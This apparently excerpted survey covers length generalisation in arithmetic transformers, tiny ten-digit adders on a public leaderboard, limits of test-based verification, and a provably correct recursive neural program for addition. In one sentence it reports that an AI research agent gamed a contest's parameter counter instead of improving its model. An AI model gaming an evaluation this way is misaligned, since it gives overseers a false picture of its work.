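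They also proved that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and coupled positions can add operands of up to 2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the vectors inside the network and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With d = 57, the limit is over a million digits. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training will find them. They also proved that a one-layer transformer needs some positional information. Without it, the first output token depends only on which tokens the question contains and which comes last, so the model must give the same first digit for 12 + 34 = and 21 + 43 =. Its accuracy can be at most 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums.

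*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* extends position coupling to sums with many operands. Adding m numbers in one pass can produce a carry as large as m − 1, so the column table grows with the number of operands. The model avoids this by writing out running totals, which reduces the task to a series of two-number additions. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each token receives two position numbers, one that identifies its column and one that links an operand to the running total it must be added to.

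### How far the models generalised

All four groups in the following table counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Experiment | Longest training operands | Longest test operands | Accuracy at the longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98%, best of 10 runs |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99%, mean of 3 runs |
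| *Position Coupling* | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95%, median of 8 runs |
| *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* | 10 operands of 10 digits | 30 operands of 30 digits | at least 90%, median |

Zhou and colleagues marked corresponding digits with matching letters instead of shared position numbers, so 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They combined these "index hints" with reversed digits and a relative position encoding called FIRE. The hints lengthen every number, and the model must also generate them in its answer. When *Position Coupling* reimplemented index hints with other encodings and trained models on up to 30 digits, the models did not get beyond 50 digits and failed completely at 70.

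With coupled positions, models trained on longer sums could add longer numbers. The one-layer models trained on sums of up to 10 digits exceeded 95% median accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits extended this to 135 digits, and training on up to 30 extended it to the test limit of 200. In a further experiment, models trained on up to 160 digits reached 500. Models with one to five layers performed similarly, and six-layer models did slightly worse, perhaps because a larger network has more ways to fit the training lengths without learning a general rule.

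McLeish and colleagues did improve accuracy by changing the network. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums longer than those in training, with operands of up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the researchers fed the input into every layer again and applied the same block of layers repeatedly. Repeating a block resembles a loop in a program, but the number of repetitions was fixed, regardless of how many columns the sum had. They also reported that their models generalised to 120 digits, six times the training length.

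These results are strong, but they are far from a guarantee. If errors in each column were independent, a model that gets 95% of 200-digit sums right would get only 60% of 2,000-digit sums right, even if it had position vectors for them. Random sums thoroughly test whether the model lines up the digits, but they are a weaker test of long carry chains because they contain few of them. The digits in a column total 9 with probability 1/10, and fewer than one random 200-digit sum in 500 contains five neighbouring columns that all do.

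### The same recipe with different random seeds

Zhou and colleagues reported their best run because results varied so much between runs. They trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. All ten had a training error close to zero after 10,000 steps and were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits. On longer sums, according to McLeish and colleagues, the results ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

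A second experiment combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. The order made a large difference even when the initial weights were the same, although some initial weights gave good results with almost any order. Performance on long sums also rose and fell during a single training run. More data may not solve the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that extra data beyond a certain amount made little difference when going from 30 digits in training to 60 in testing.

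Two models can have the same design and the same perfect score on short sums, yet only one of them can add 100-digit numbers. Short sums cannot distinguish the two, so anyone verifying a trained network has to test it on long ones. In the *Position Coupling* experiments, the researchers kept the version of the model from each training run that had the lowest error on a separate set of 200-digit sums. The model never trained on those sums, but they influenced which weights the researchers evaluated. The median accuracy therefore reflects both training and this selection step, and might be lower for someone who had only short sums to select by.

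### Layout, distance, carries and size

A longer sum has more positions and larger numbers than a short one, its matching digits are further apart, and its carries can travel further. Several experiments changed one or two of these properties and kept the rest fixed.

Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, in a format such as 49+07=056. This training set includes all 200 column cases, so it covers every local rule that longer addition requires. A one-layer model with ordinary absolute positions solved 92.00% of the sums in the training format, but 0.08% when each number had one more zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. The extra zeros changed only the layout, not the values, significant digits or carries.

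Adding the three-digit format to the training data, still with numbers below 100, raised accuracy on the reformatted sums to 44.26%. But the model solved none of the larger sums that involve no carry into the hundreds, such as 241+320=0561. These sums are no longer than the reformatted ones and use the same positions, so the model failed to generalise to larger magnitudes. The test only partly separates this failure from trouble with the format, because the model still got more than half of the small sums wrong in the three-digit format.

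The training data helps explain the failure. When both operands are below 100, their hundreds digits are 0, so the hundreds digit of the answer is just the carry from the tens. The rules "write the carry" and "add the two digits and the carry" therefore give the same answer on every training sum, but they differ when a hundreds digit is not 0. In a related model, Shintani found that the network strongly favored the digit predicted by the first rule. Adding training examples aimed at this confusion reversed this bias, while adding the same amount of ordinary data did not.

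After its upper digits were corrected, the model still made errors in the lower ones. On three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, it got the top two digits right in 68.88% of cases, but it got both lower digits right in only 4.82% of those cases. Training on examples that taught the lower digits together with correct upper ones raised accuracy on whole answers to between 54.1% and 70.0%, depending on the test set, compared with between 31.0% and 41.6% for an equal amount of control data. In a larger two-layer model, nearly all remaining errors with correct upper digits were in the tens digit. A final set of targeted examples raised that model's accuracy on the hardest sums from 66.4% to 82.2%.

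Shintani describes these as successive stages of failure, and the matched control data are good evidence that each correction worked because of its content. But every correction adds data chosen after looking at the errors, so the later scores no longer measure generalisation from two-digit sums. It's also unclear how far the sequence applies to other models. These networks are tiny, and the two-digit models were trained on only one length, whereas the models that reached 200 digits were trained on many.

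*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) examined distance separately from position. In ordinary notation, matching digits of two n-digit operands are n + 1 tokens apart, so a longer sum requires attention over a distance that may not have occurred in training. Models had to copy ten earlier tokens after a delay. They were trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens and tested on others. The input length stayed at 256 tokens, so the test used no new positions, but accuracy still fell outside the training range. RoPE, the positional encoding in many current language models, did worst, and a model with no explicit positional encoding did best. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but less than proportionally.

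That ranking may not hold for addition. Zhou and colleagues found that models with FIRE, which Nevermann and Gros did not test, clearly outperformed models without position encoding on long sums. Nevermann and Gros's study does help explain why shared position numbers are effective. Matching digits get the same number however many tokens lie between them, so the model does not have to handle unfamiliar distances in longer sums.

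Changing the base in which numbers are written can isolate the effect of carries. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained models to calculate 3n + 1 for odd numbers and n/2 for even ones. When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry out of each digit depends only on that digit. For example, a 3 gives 9 plus an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2, so the outgoing carry is always 1. In base 8, a 5 gives 15 plus the incoming carry, so the outgoing carry may be 1 or 2, and a change in one carry can pass through a chain of such digits to the front of the number. The models needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8, although the same numbers are longer in base 6. The tests used new numbers from the training range, so neither length nor magnitude can explain the difference. With training sets just too small for 90% accuracy, the base-8 models did worse as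 the chains of such digits grew longer.

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors on long sums were about equally common with and without a carry. The two results are compatible if the order in which a model writes the digits matters. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's models wrote the highest digit first, so they had to work out the whole chain of carries before starting. Zhou and colleagues' models wrote the lowest digit first, so they could work through the chain one step at a time. Their remaining errors were mostly single wrong digits, spread fairly evenly over the columns.

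A problem can also grow without containing larger numbers. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on networks of connected calculations in which every result is a remainder after division by 23, and each value from 0 to 22 is a single token. Standard transformers that wrote out their steps became much less accurate as the networks grew beyond the 32 values in training. A model that applied the same layers repeatedly, and was trained on the correct intermediate values, solved problems several times larger with perfect accuracy. This shows generalisation to more steps, but the experiment did not test larger numbers or multi-digit carries.

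### Multiplication

If the second operand in written multiplication always has two digits, each column contains at most two products and the carry never exceeds 17, so a fixed table covers every case. *Position Coupling* trained models on this task with first operands of up to 40 digits and tested them on longer ones. One-layer models could not learn the training examples, but models with two or more layers generalised to longer first operands.

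McLeish and colleagues trained repeated-layer models to multiply numbers of up to 15 digits, with both operands varying in length. The models achieved near-perfect accuracy within that range, using eight times as much computation as in the addition experiments. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* combined written intermediate steps with three position numbers per token to handle longer operands than those in training. After training on operands of at most 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%.

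Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the dependencies between distant digits, to which researchers usually attribute the difficulty of multiplication, come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself. He placed the product of every pair of binary digits in a grid and trained a cellular automaton, a system in which every cell changes by the same rule and receives information only from its neighbours. At each step, the products move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where each row collects the products for one binary place. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the places receive 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the lowest. Carrying then gives 100011, which is 35.

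Wei trained his 321-parameter network on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. The products arrive in the first column one at a time, which avoids the growing carries of ordinary column multiplication. A cell in that column holds a remainder of at most 1, and in each step it receives at most 1 from the diagonal and a carry from the cell below. If no cell exceeds 3 before a step, that carry is at most 1, and no cell exceeds 3 afterwards. The correct rule therefore involves a limited set of neighbourhoods at any length, and in principle somebody could check the trained network on all of them. The reported test is much weaker. It used 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits, and 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

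Wei also trained transformers and other networks on the grid. They predicted single steps perfectly, but when they had to repeat the step, their accuracy fell to zero beyond the training lengths. The successful system combines a suitable layout with a local rule, a loop and rounding to whole numbers after every step. It still needs slightly more steps than the number has bits, because information from distant digits has to cross the grid. The experiment supports the claim that multiplication can be done with local steps, but it gives little reason to expect that rearranging the input would make an ordinary transformer reliable.

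### How much of the algorithm the researchers supply

The main objection to these successes is that the researchers did part of the addition themselves. Lining up the columns is the step that changes with length, and Zhou and colleagues identified it as the chief obstacle. Shared position numbers line up the columns before the network starts. The network then has to learn only a rule with 200 cases, all of which appear many times in the 30-digit training sums. *Position Coupling* describes its method as a way to build known structure into a transformer, and leaves tasks with unknown structure to future work. Wei's grid supplies even more, since it contains all the products before the network starts, and the network learns from correct examples of each step.

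One reply is that people receive similar help. Children learn to write numbers underneath each other before they add them, and we still say they did the sum themselves. The network also still has to learn the table of digit sums and that three digits in the previous column determine the carry. The labels do not guarantee success either. When Shintani gave his tiny one-layer model a simplified version of coupled positions, it solved 79.90% of the two-digit sums, but none after the layout changed.

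McLeish and colleagues also reply that Abacus embeddings are not specific to addition. The same models learned addition and subtraction together and generalised to longer numbers in both. In a sorting task, the embeddings raised accuracy on longer numbers from 55.32% with FIRE to 68.63%. On longer lists, however, accuracy fell from 21.35% to 9.67%, as one would expect from a method that labels the digits within a number but not the number's place in the list. The researchers did not test tasks in ordinary language.

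The objection holds against the claim that transformers discover column addition from examples alone. It matters much less for verification, where supplying the alignment can even help. A few lines of ordinary code calculate the position numbers, and one can prove that this code labels the columns correctly for numbers of any length. A verifier would still have to prove that, in the learned part of the model, attention selects the right digits and the later layers apply the column rule at every position.

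## Ten-digit adding transformers and what ten thousand tests can show

A transformer that only has to add numbers of up to ten digits has a finite number of possible inputs and doesn't need to generalise to longer numbers. It can also be small enough for a person to read every weight. In early 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. He then opened the problem to the public through a leaderboard called AdderBoard. By April, its smallest entry had ten parameters.

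### Rules and records

The operands can be any whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. An entry must contain at least one attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The code that runs it must work just as well for any other task, so entrants cannot pair the digits or store the carry outside the network. They can choose the input format, such as reversed digits. A checking program tests each entry on 10 chosen edge cases and 10,000 random pairs, and the pass mark is 99%.

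AdderBoard has one category in which entrants set the weights by hand and another in which a general-purpose training method has to find them. In April 2026, the smallest hand-set model had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, both with perfect scores. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters. The lowest figure so far comes from *Infinity Machine* (2026), which reports that an AI research agent designed a 5-parameter model in eight minutes. The model answered all 10,010 problems correctly with each of three random seeds.

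These records depend heavily on how one counts parameters. AdderBoard counts a value once if several weights share it, and ignores fixed sinusoidal position encodings. One hand-set design has 95 non-zero weights, or 36 parameters if copies and repeated values don't add to the count. The code for *TinyAdder* includes a 9-parameter version that its author describes as pushing the rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets out stricter rules for a parallel contest, which also counts frozen weights. In a later session, the agent in *Infinity Machine* gamed the parameter counter instead of improving the model.

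### A transformer that holds the whole sum in one number

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the 36-parameter design. It pads both operands to ten digits and the answer to eleven, and writes the highest digit first.

The design aligns the digits by giving each one its place value. It uses ALiBi, a positional method that lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. Attention exponentiates the scores to get its weights, so a penalty of log 10 per token divides the weight by ten for each token of distance. The first layer uses this decay to turn each digit's distance from the start marker, plus sign or equals sign before it into a power of ten. The first digit of each operand gets the largest power, and matching digits get the same power.

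The first layer then multiplies each digit by its power of ten. The second layer attends equally to all positions, which averages their values, so the result is the total divided by the number of positions. The design divides the candidate digits by the same number, which cancels the division.

The model counts the digits it has already written as negative, so the total is always the part of the sum left to write. For 58 + 67, the total starts at 125. In the hundreds place this is 1.25, which the model compares with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, ..., 9.5. The nearest is 1.5, so it writes 1. The remaining 25 is 2.5 tens, so it writes 2. The remaining 5 is equally close to 4.5 and 5.5, so the design has to round up at the last digit to write 5.

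No part of this network computes a carry. When 8 + 7 gives 15, the ten goes into a total that already includes the tens. The five-parameter model in *Infinity Machine*, by contrast, works column by column. Its position encoding repeats every 11 tokens, which is the distance between matching digits in two ten-digit operands with a separator between them. A gate supplies the carry. The network can obtain it only because its output digits become part of its input.

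Papailiopoulos calls an entry with hand-set weights a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition. But the designer has to prove that the weights work for every pair of ten-digit numbers, because a perfect score on 10,010 problems leaves nearly all pairs untested. The proof must also account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

### Numerical precision

A computer's usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers represents every whole number exactly up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not the next one. The sum of two ten-digit numbers can reach 19,999,999,998, so the 36-parameter design uses the 64-bit format, which is exact for whole numbers up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. A version for 20-digit numbers would fail even with the right weights, because the sums would exceed that limit.

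The network's attention weights are also only approximately powers of ten. The designer added a constant of −30 to the scores to make the decay very close to exponential. This leaves a relative error of roughly e⁻³⁰, or one part in 10¹³, which is a few thousandths of a unit in the largest sums. A proof that the network adds correctly would have to show that such errors never change a digit.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved more general results about precision. They studied how wide a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to be to handle n-digit numbers. For addition, a constant width is enough if the number of bits per value can grow with the logarithm of the input length, and a width of order n² is enough if the number of bits is constant.

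Low precision does much more damage on harder tasks. With a constant number of bits, no width polynomial in the input size is enough to add many numbers at once or to multiply, because single neurons cannot hold the intermediate results. With logarithmic precision, a constant width is enough for adding many numbers, and a width of order n² is enough for multiplication. In experiments, lower precision did little harm to addition but made Llama 3.1 8B and models trained from scratch much worse at the other two tasks.

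The running-total design doesn't meet the conditions of the logarithmic-precision theorem. It needs about 3.3 bits per decimal digit, so its precision must grow in proportion to the length of the numbers. The networks in the theorem have to spread a long number over many positions instead. Like the hand-set entries, these networks show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

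### What training finds

The designer of the 36-parameter model doubts that training could find it. Its very large output scores would make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision. He thinks training might find a related method, but only some algorithms are likely to be learnable.

Zarechnev's 57-parameter model shows that training can find some very small solutions. It has one layer and writes the lowest digit first. He started with a 242-parameter model and shrank it in twelve steps, often by looking at the trained weights and removing or merging those that had become redundant. For example, one version learned to place the ten digits on an almost perfect circle, so he required a circle in the next version, which needed one fewer parameter.

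The choice of training examples also mattered. Long carry chains are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples carry-heavy, then phased these out on a fixed schedule. Before this change, about one random seed in ten produced a successful 75-parameter model. Afterwards, all three seeds he tried with 74 parameters succeeded. He describes this as a rise to 100%, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

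Zarechnev measures a "discoverability gap" between what a transformer can represent and what training finds. His trained 57-parameter model is about 1.4 times the size of the hand-set models he compares it with, which have 36 to 40 parameters. It is 5.7 times the size of the 10-parameter entry on the leaderboard, so the measured gap depends on how much work people have put into shrinking the hand-set models. The count of 57 also excludes the constants of the position encoding, which he fixed after an earlier model had learned similar values.

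The perfect score doesn't show how the trained model adds. One passage in the write-up says that the model must work out carries from the operands alone, while another says that it passes them through the digits it has written. Zarechnev, who goes by evindor on the leaderboard, calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

### What 10,000 correct answers establish

A model that is wrong on a fraction p of the 10²⁰ ordered pairs has probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of answering all of 10,000 independent random tests correctly. This is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so a perfect score gives 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.03%. That still allows up to 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong pairs. Reaching the 99% pass mark is much weaker evidence, because a model that is wrong on 10¹⁸ pairs has about an even chance of doing so.

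The calculation assumes that the test pairs had no influence on the model. AdderBoard uses a fixed public seed, so anyone can generate the pairs in advance. Zarechnev also required a perfect score on the same 10,010 problems at each of his twelve steps. A model with 57 parameters has little room to memorise them, so the effect is probably small. But a strict guarantee would require new random pairs drawn after the weights are final.

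A more serious limitation is that rare kinds of sums hardly ever appear in the sample. Two random digits total 10 or more with probability 0.45 and exactly 9 with probability 0.1. A carry that starts in the lowest column passes through the other nine only if each of them totals 9, which has probability

0.45 × 0.1⁹ = 0.45 × 10⁻⁹.

A tester would need more than two billion random pairs to expect one such sum, although 45 billion of them exist.

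A network can therefore follow a wrong rule and still pass. Suppose it computes the carry into each column from only the w columns to its right, treating any carry from further right as zero. It makes a mistake whenever a column produces a carry and the next w columns to the left each total 9. For ten-digit operands, the probability of this is about (10 − w) × 0.45 × 0.1ʷ.

| Columns examined (w) | Random sums it gets wrong | Chance of 10,000 correct answers |
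|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.31% | practically 0 |
| 4 | 0.027% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.0023% | 80% |

The rule with w = 3 would easily pass the 99% mark. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu openly proposed to exploit this margin by examining only two lower columns, and expected 99.5% accuracy. That figure fits a single column, where the rule fails with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5. A ten-digit sum has eight places where this failure can occur, so by the calculation above his rule would get only about 96.4% of whole sums right, which is below the 99% mark.

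Trained networks do learn rules of this kind. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), by Quirke and Barez, describes a one-layer model for five-digit sums that looks back only two columns. The same formula, with 5 in place of 10, predicts errors on 1.35% of random sums. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez reproduced the model and counted 12,621 errors in a million questions, or 1.26%.

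Chosen edge cases expose such rules well. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the ones column produces a carry and the other nine columns each total 9, so every rule in the table gives a wrong answer. But Paradigm's contest sets its pass mark at 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so a model can fail all ten edge cases and still qualify.

Passing the edge cases doesn't prove the network correct either, because they only catch mistakes that somebody thought of. For example, in 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry passes only through columns that contain a 9 and a 0. A column with a 4 and a 5 also totals 9, but the network may represent it with slightly different internal values, one of which could fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

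Passing a finite set of tests proves a network correct only if one can show that no network of the relevant kind could pass them all and fail elsewhere. If a network has enough spare neurons to change its answer for one particular pair of operands, then for every pair there are weights that give a wrong answer only there. A test set that could verify all such networks would have to contain every pair. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) argues that even slightly more capacity than a task requires makes it hard to certify a network from examples. Its experiments use transformers with about 205,000 parameters on binary addition of 8 to 12 bits. AdderBoard's entries are far smaller and have less capacity for isolated errors, but someone would still have to prove from the weights that there are none.

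### Circuits verified by intervention

Examining the inside of a network can reveal which rule it follows. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 transformers, most with two or three layers, to add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The models wrote the leftmost digit of each answer first. To help them learn long carry chains, the researchers altered 60% of the training data to include more edge cases.

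The researchers derived an algorithm from the trained models that sorts columns into three types. A column that totals 10 or more has the value 1, because it always produces a carry. A column that totals 8 or less has the value 0. A column that totals 9 is uncertain and takes the value of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the ones have the value 1, so both become 1 and the answer, 1003, begins with 1.

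An induction over the columns proves this algorithm correct for numbers of any length. Quirke and colleagues instead tested it on a million sums and found no errors. Both the proof and the test cover only the algorithm, so the researchers had to show separately that the trained networks carry it out.

They first measured accuracy, counting a model as accurate if it got fewer than ten questions out of a million wrong. Of the 46 models, 29 met this standard. By their confidence interval, even a model with no errors in a million could have a true error rate as high as 3.69 per million, so the test cannot establish "six nines", an accuracy of 99.9999%.

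Quirke and colleagues call a part of the network verified when it has passed a series of experiments. A program searches for the attention heads and MLP layers that might perform each step. It checks that they attend to the right digits and act in the right order, then disables each one to see whether the predicted errors appear. The search found a complete set of parts in all 27 accurate models that could add. In four of these models, the researchers also changed the internal value of a single carry, and only the answer digit affected by that carry changed.

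These experiments make it very likely that the models use something close to the algorithm, but they do not rule out rare errors. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept the 48 parts on their map and replaced the activity of the other 104 with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, whereas it retained none when they kept random sets of 48 parts instead. With a harsher form of replacement, the mapped parts retained 62%. The map therefore identifies the parts responsible for most of the model's accuracy, but it cannot explain an accuracy of 99.999%, because the last few errors may depend on parts it leaves out.

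### Reusing addition for subtraction

Subtraction has a similar structure. A column needs a borrow if its upper digit is smaller than the lower one and needs none if it is larger. If the two are equal, the borrow depends on the column to the right. Subtraction was harder for the models to learn, and only two of the seven trained on it alone met the accuracy standard. Quirke and colleagues therefore copied the weights of accurate addition models into 14 larger networks and trained most of them on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

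The networks adapted the addition circuits instead of building separate ones. In one example, 42 of the 48 copied parts still helped with addition, 40 helped with subtractions with positive answers, and 29 helped with subtractions with negative answers. A part that had added two digits typically also learned to subtract them in either order. When the researchers restored the copied weights every 100 steps, accuracy fell, so the parts had to change to learn subtraction.

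Models that learned both operations from scratch also shared parts between them, so copying was not essential. Copying also did not preserve the original circuit's accuracy. An 11-digit model that started from a highly accurate addition model got 11,066 out of a million additions wrong after further training, while one trained from scratch got none wrong.

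## A recursive neural program verified for numbers of any length

Induction over the columns needs a network that does the same thing in every column and passes on only the carry. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) trained such a network and proved that it adds numbers of any length correctly. They also verified networks for three sorting tasks, and described these proofs as the first guarantees of perfect generalisation for learned neural programs. Their addition network controls a small machine that moves pointers over a grid of digits, rather than reading the sum as text, and the proof depends on the design of that machine.

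### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

The machine comes from *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015). Its grid, or scratch pad, has one row for each operand, one for the carries and one for the answer. Each row has a pointer, and all four start at the rightmost column.

The controller is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, which processes one input at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, at every step. At each step of an addition, the controller receives the values under the four pointers, a learned vector that identifies the current subprogram, and three arguments. It outputs the next subprogram to call, its arguments, and the probability that the current subprogram should end. If this probability exceeds 0.5, control returns to the caller.

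Addition uses five subprograms:

- ADD adds two whole numbers by calling ADD1 and LSHIFT.
- ADD1 adds the digits in the current column, writes the result digit and calls CARRY if necessary.
- CARRY moves the carry pointer one column to the left, writes a 1 and moves the pointer back.
- LSHIFT moves the pointers one column to the left.
- ACT moves a single pointer or writes a single value, and is the only subprogram that acts on the grid directly.

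The same LSTM executes every subprogram. When one subprogram calls another, the machine saves the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new subprogram with a hidden state of zeros. When the new subprogram ends, the machine restores the caller's hidden state.

The training data consists of execution traces, which record all the correct calls, arguments and returns for example problems. Reed and de Freitas trained the system on sums of up to 20 digits, and it solved sums of every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. Much of this success probably comes from the pointers, which let the network work on one column at a time. An LSTM without subprograms also reached just over 2,000 digits when they fed it the matching digits of each column together, although it needed twice as many examples. The system did less well at bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours.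 After training on lists of up to 20 numbers, it failed at around 60 because the pointers moved the wrong number of steps.

### One sum, two traces

Cai and colleagues kept this architecture and changed the training traces so that ADD calls itself. One of their training problems was 109 + 101 = 210. The ordinary and the recursive program handle it as follows, with indentation marking the steps inside a call:

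```
Ordinary                        Recursive

ADD                             ADD
    ADD1 (write 0, carry 1)         ADD1 (write 0, carry 1)
    LSHIFT                          LSHIFT
    ADD1 (write 1)                  ADD
    LSHIFT                              ADD1 (write 1)
    ADD1 (write 2)                      LSHIFT
    LSHIFT                              ADD

ADD1 (write 2)

LSHIFT

ADD (no digits left)
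```

Both programs write the same digits and make the same pointer moves, but they differ in how long a call to ADD lasts. In the ordinary program, one call lasts for the whole sum. The hidden state changes at every step and can retain information about all the earlier columns, including how many there were.

In the recursive program, each call to ADD handles one column, moves the pointers and calls ADD again. The new call starts with a hidden state of zeros, so information from earlier columns can reach it only through the grid. It reads only the four grid values under the pointers, one of which is the carry, so its computation does not depend on how many columns came before.

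Each unfinished call takes up space on the stack, so a long sum could produce a very deep stack. But the recursive call is the last thing ADD does, so the machine can discard the caller's saved state, a technique called tail-call optimisation.

### From a finite check to every sum

The proof compares the trained model M with a reference program P, which is an ordinary program that makes the correct calls. A step input consists of the values under the pointers, the current subprogram and its arguments. Let V be the set of all sequences of step inputs that can occur within a single call when P works on a valid problem. Cai and colleagues state the theorem as

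for all i in V, M(i) ⇓ P(i).

The arrow means that M, given the sequence i, produces the same next output as P. That output includes the next call, its arguments and the decision whether to return.

This implies, by induction on the number of steps, that M and P agree on whole problems. Both start with the same grid, the same pointers and an initial call to ADD. If they have behaved identically so far, the grid, pointers and stack are the same in both runs, and the current call has received the same sequence of step inputs. That sequence belongs to V, so M produces the same next output as P. The two runs therefore agree until the end, however long the numbers are. The induction over columns shows that P's answer is the correct sum, so M's answer is correct too.

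V is finite for recursive addition because each call has a fixed number of steps and each step input has finitely many possible values. To construct V, Cai and colleagues start with everything the controller could observe at the beginning of ADD. They follow the reference program to find what the controller could observe next, including after each subprogram returns, and repeat this until they have covered every case. They then choose a verification set of addition problems that together produce every sequence in V. If the trained model's traces match the reference program's on all of these problems, the theorem is true.

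Two adjacent columns are enough for this check. A call to ADD first receives the values in the current column and then, after LSHIFT, those in the next column, where CARRY also writes. Later calls handle the columns further left, and each starts with its hidden state set to zeros.

Each of the two columns has 100 possible pairs of digits, and the carry into the right-hand column is 0 or 1, which gives 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases. The leftmost column of a sum has an empty column to its left, which adds more cases. There are 100 with an incoming carry of 0, because a single-digit operand may be 0, and 81 with a carry of 1, because an operand with several digits cannot begin with 0. The total is 20,181, which matches the size of the verification set that Cai and colleagues report for addition.

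The column rule has only 200 cases. The check needs about 100 times as many because the controller has already received the next column's digits when it makes the recursive call, and in principle any combination of the two columns could lead it to make the wrong call. Adding numbers of at most four digits can produce all these cases. One column creates the incoming carry, two are under test, and a fourth goes in front if the left tested column contains a 0. A test on numbers below 10,000 can therefore prove that the system adds million-digit numbers correctly.

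The model's training set contained 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, which cover at most 600 of the 20,181 cases. The trained model still produced the correct trace on the entire verification set.

### The same test scores without a proof

Cai and colleagues trained the ordinary program on the same 200 sums. Both versions solved every sum in tests of up to 5,000 digits, but the proof covers only the recursive version. In the ordinary program, each additional column lengthens the sequence of step inputs within ADD, so V contains sequences of unlimited length. Testing selected sums cannot rule out that the hidden state drifts slightly with each column and causes an error after 6,000 columns, or after an unusual pattern of digits.

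A computer stores the hidden state with limited precision, so the number of possible states is finite. But an LSTM with two layers of 256 units, the size that Reed and de Freitas used, keeps 1,024 numbers between steps. At 32 bits each, these numbers can represent 2³²⁷⁶⁸ states, far too many to check.

In other experiments, ordinary programs did fail this way. When Cai and colleagues trained both versions of addition on only five one-digit sums, the recursive version could solve long sums built from those digit pairs, such as 822 + 233, but the ordinary version could not. They also trained both versions of quicksort, a faster sorting method, on four lists of five numbers. The ordinary version sorted all 30 test lists of length 7, but only 73.3% at length 11 and 3.33% at length 30. The recursive version sorted every list up to the longest length tested, 70.

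The Neural GPU is a network that repeatedly applies the same local operation to a grid. According to Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, it learned binary addition from numbers of up to about 20 digits and generalised to thousands of digits. In later tests, it failed when many carries followed one another. It could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had many leading zeros.

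The verified quicksort is a counterexample, at least under the assumptions of its proof, to the claim in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) that neural networks cannot guarantee correct results even for sorting. The paper argues that success on some larger inputs does not guarantee success on all others, which is true of the ordinary programs.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee covers the controller together with its grid, pointers and stack, which are conventional software. It holds only if the pointers move as instructed, the grid stores values correctly, and there is enough memory for the numbers. If a bug made LSHIFT move the carry pointer two columns instead of one, the answers would be wrong even if the network made every call correctly. The pointers also line up the columns for the network, much as shared position numbers do for a transformer.

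The check also relies on the reference program being correct, since a model that matched a faulty program would pass. For addition, P is easy to prove correct. But anyone with a correct program can run it, and has little practical reason to train a network to imitate it. Kant similarly points out that full execution traces for training are available only for tasks that people already know how to carry out. Learned programs would be more useful for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is inadequate there, because the number of cases could be infinite.

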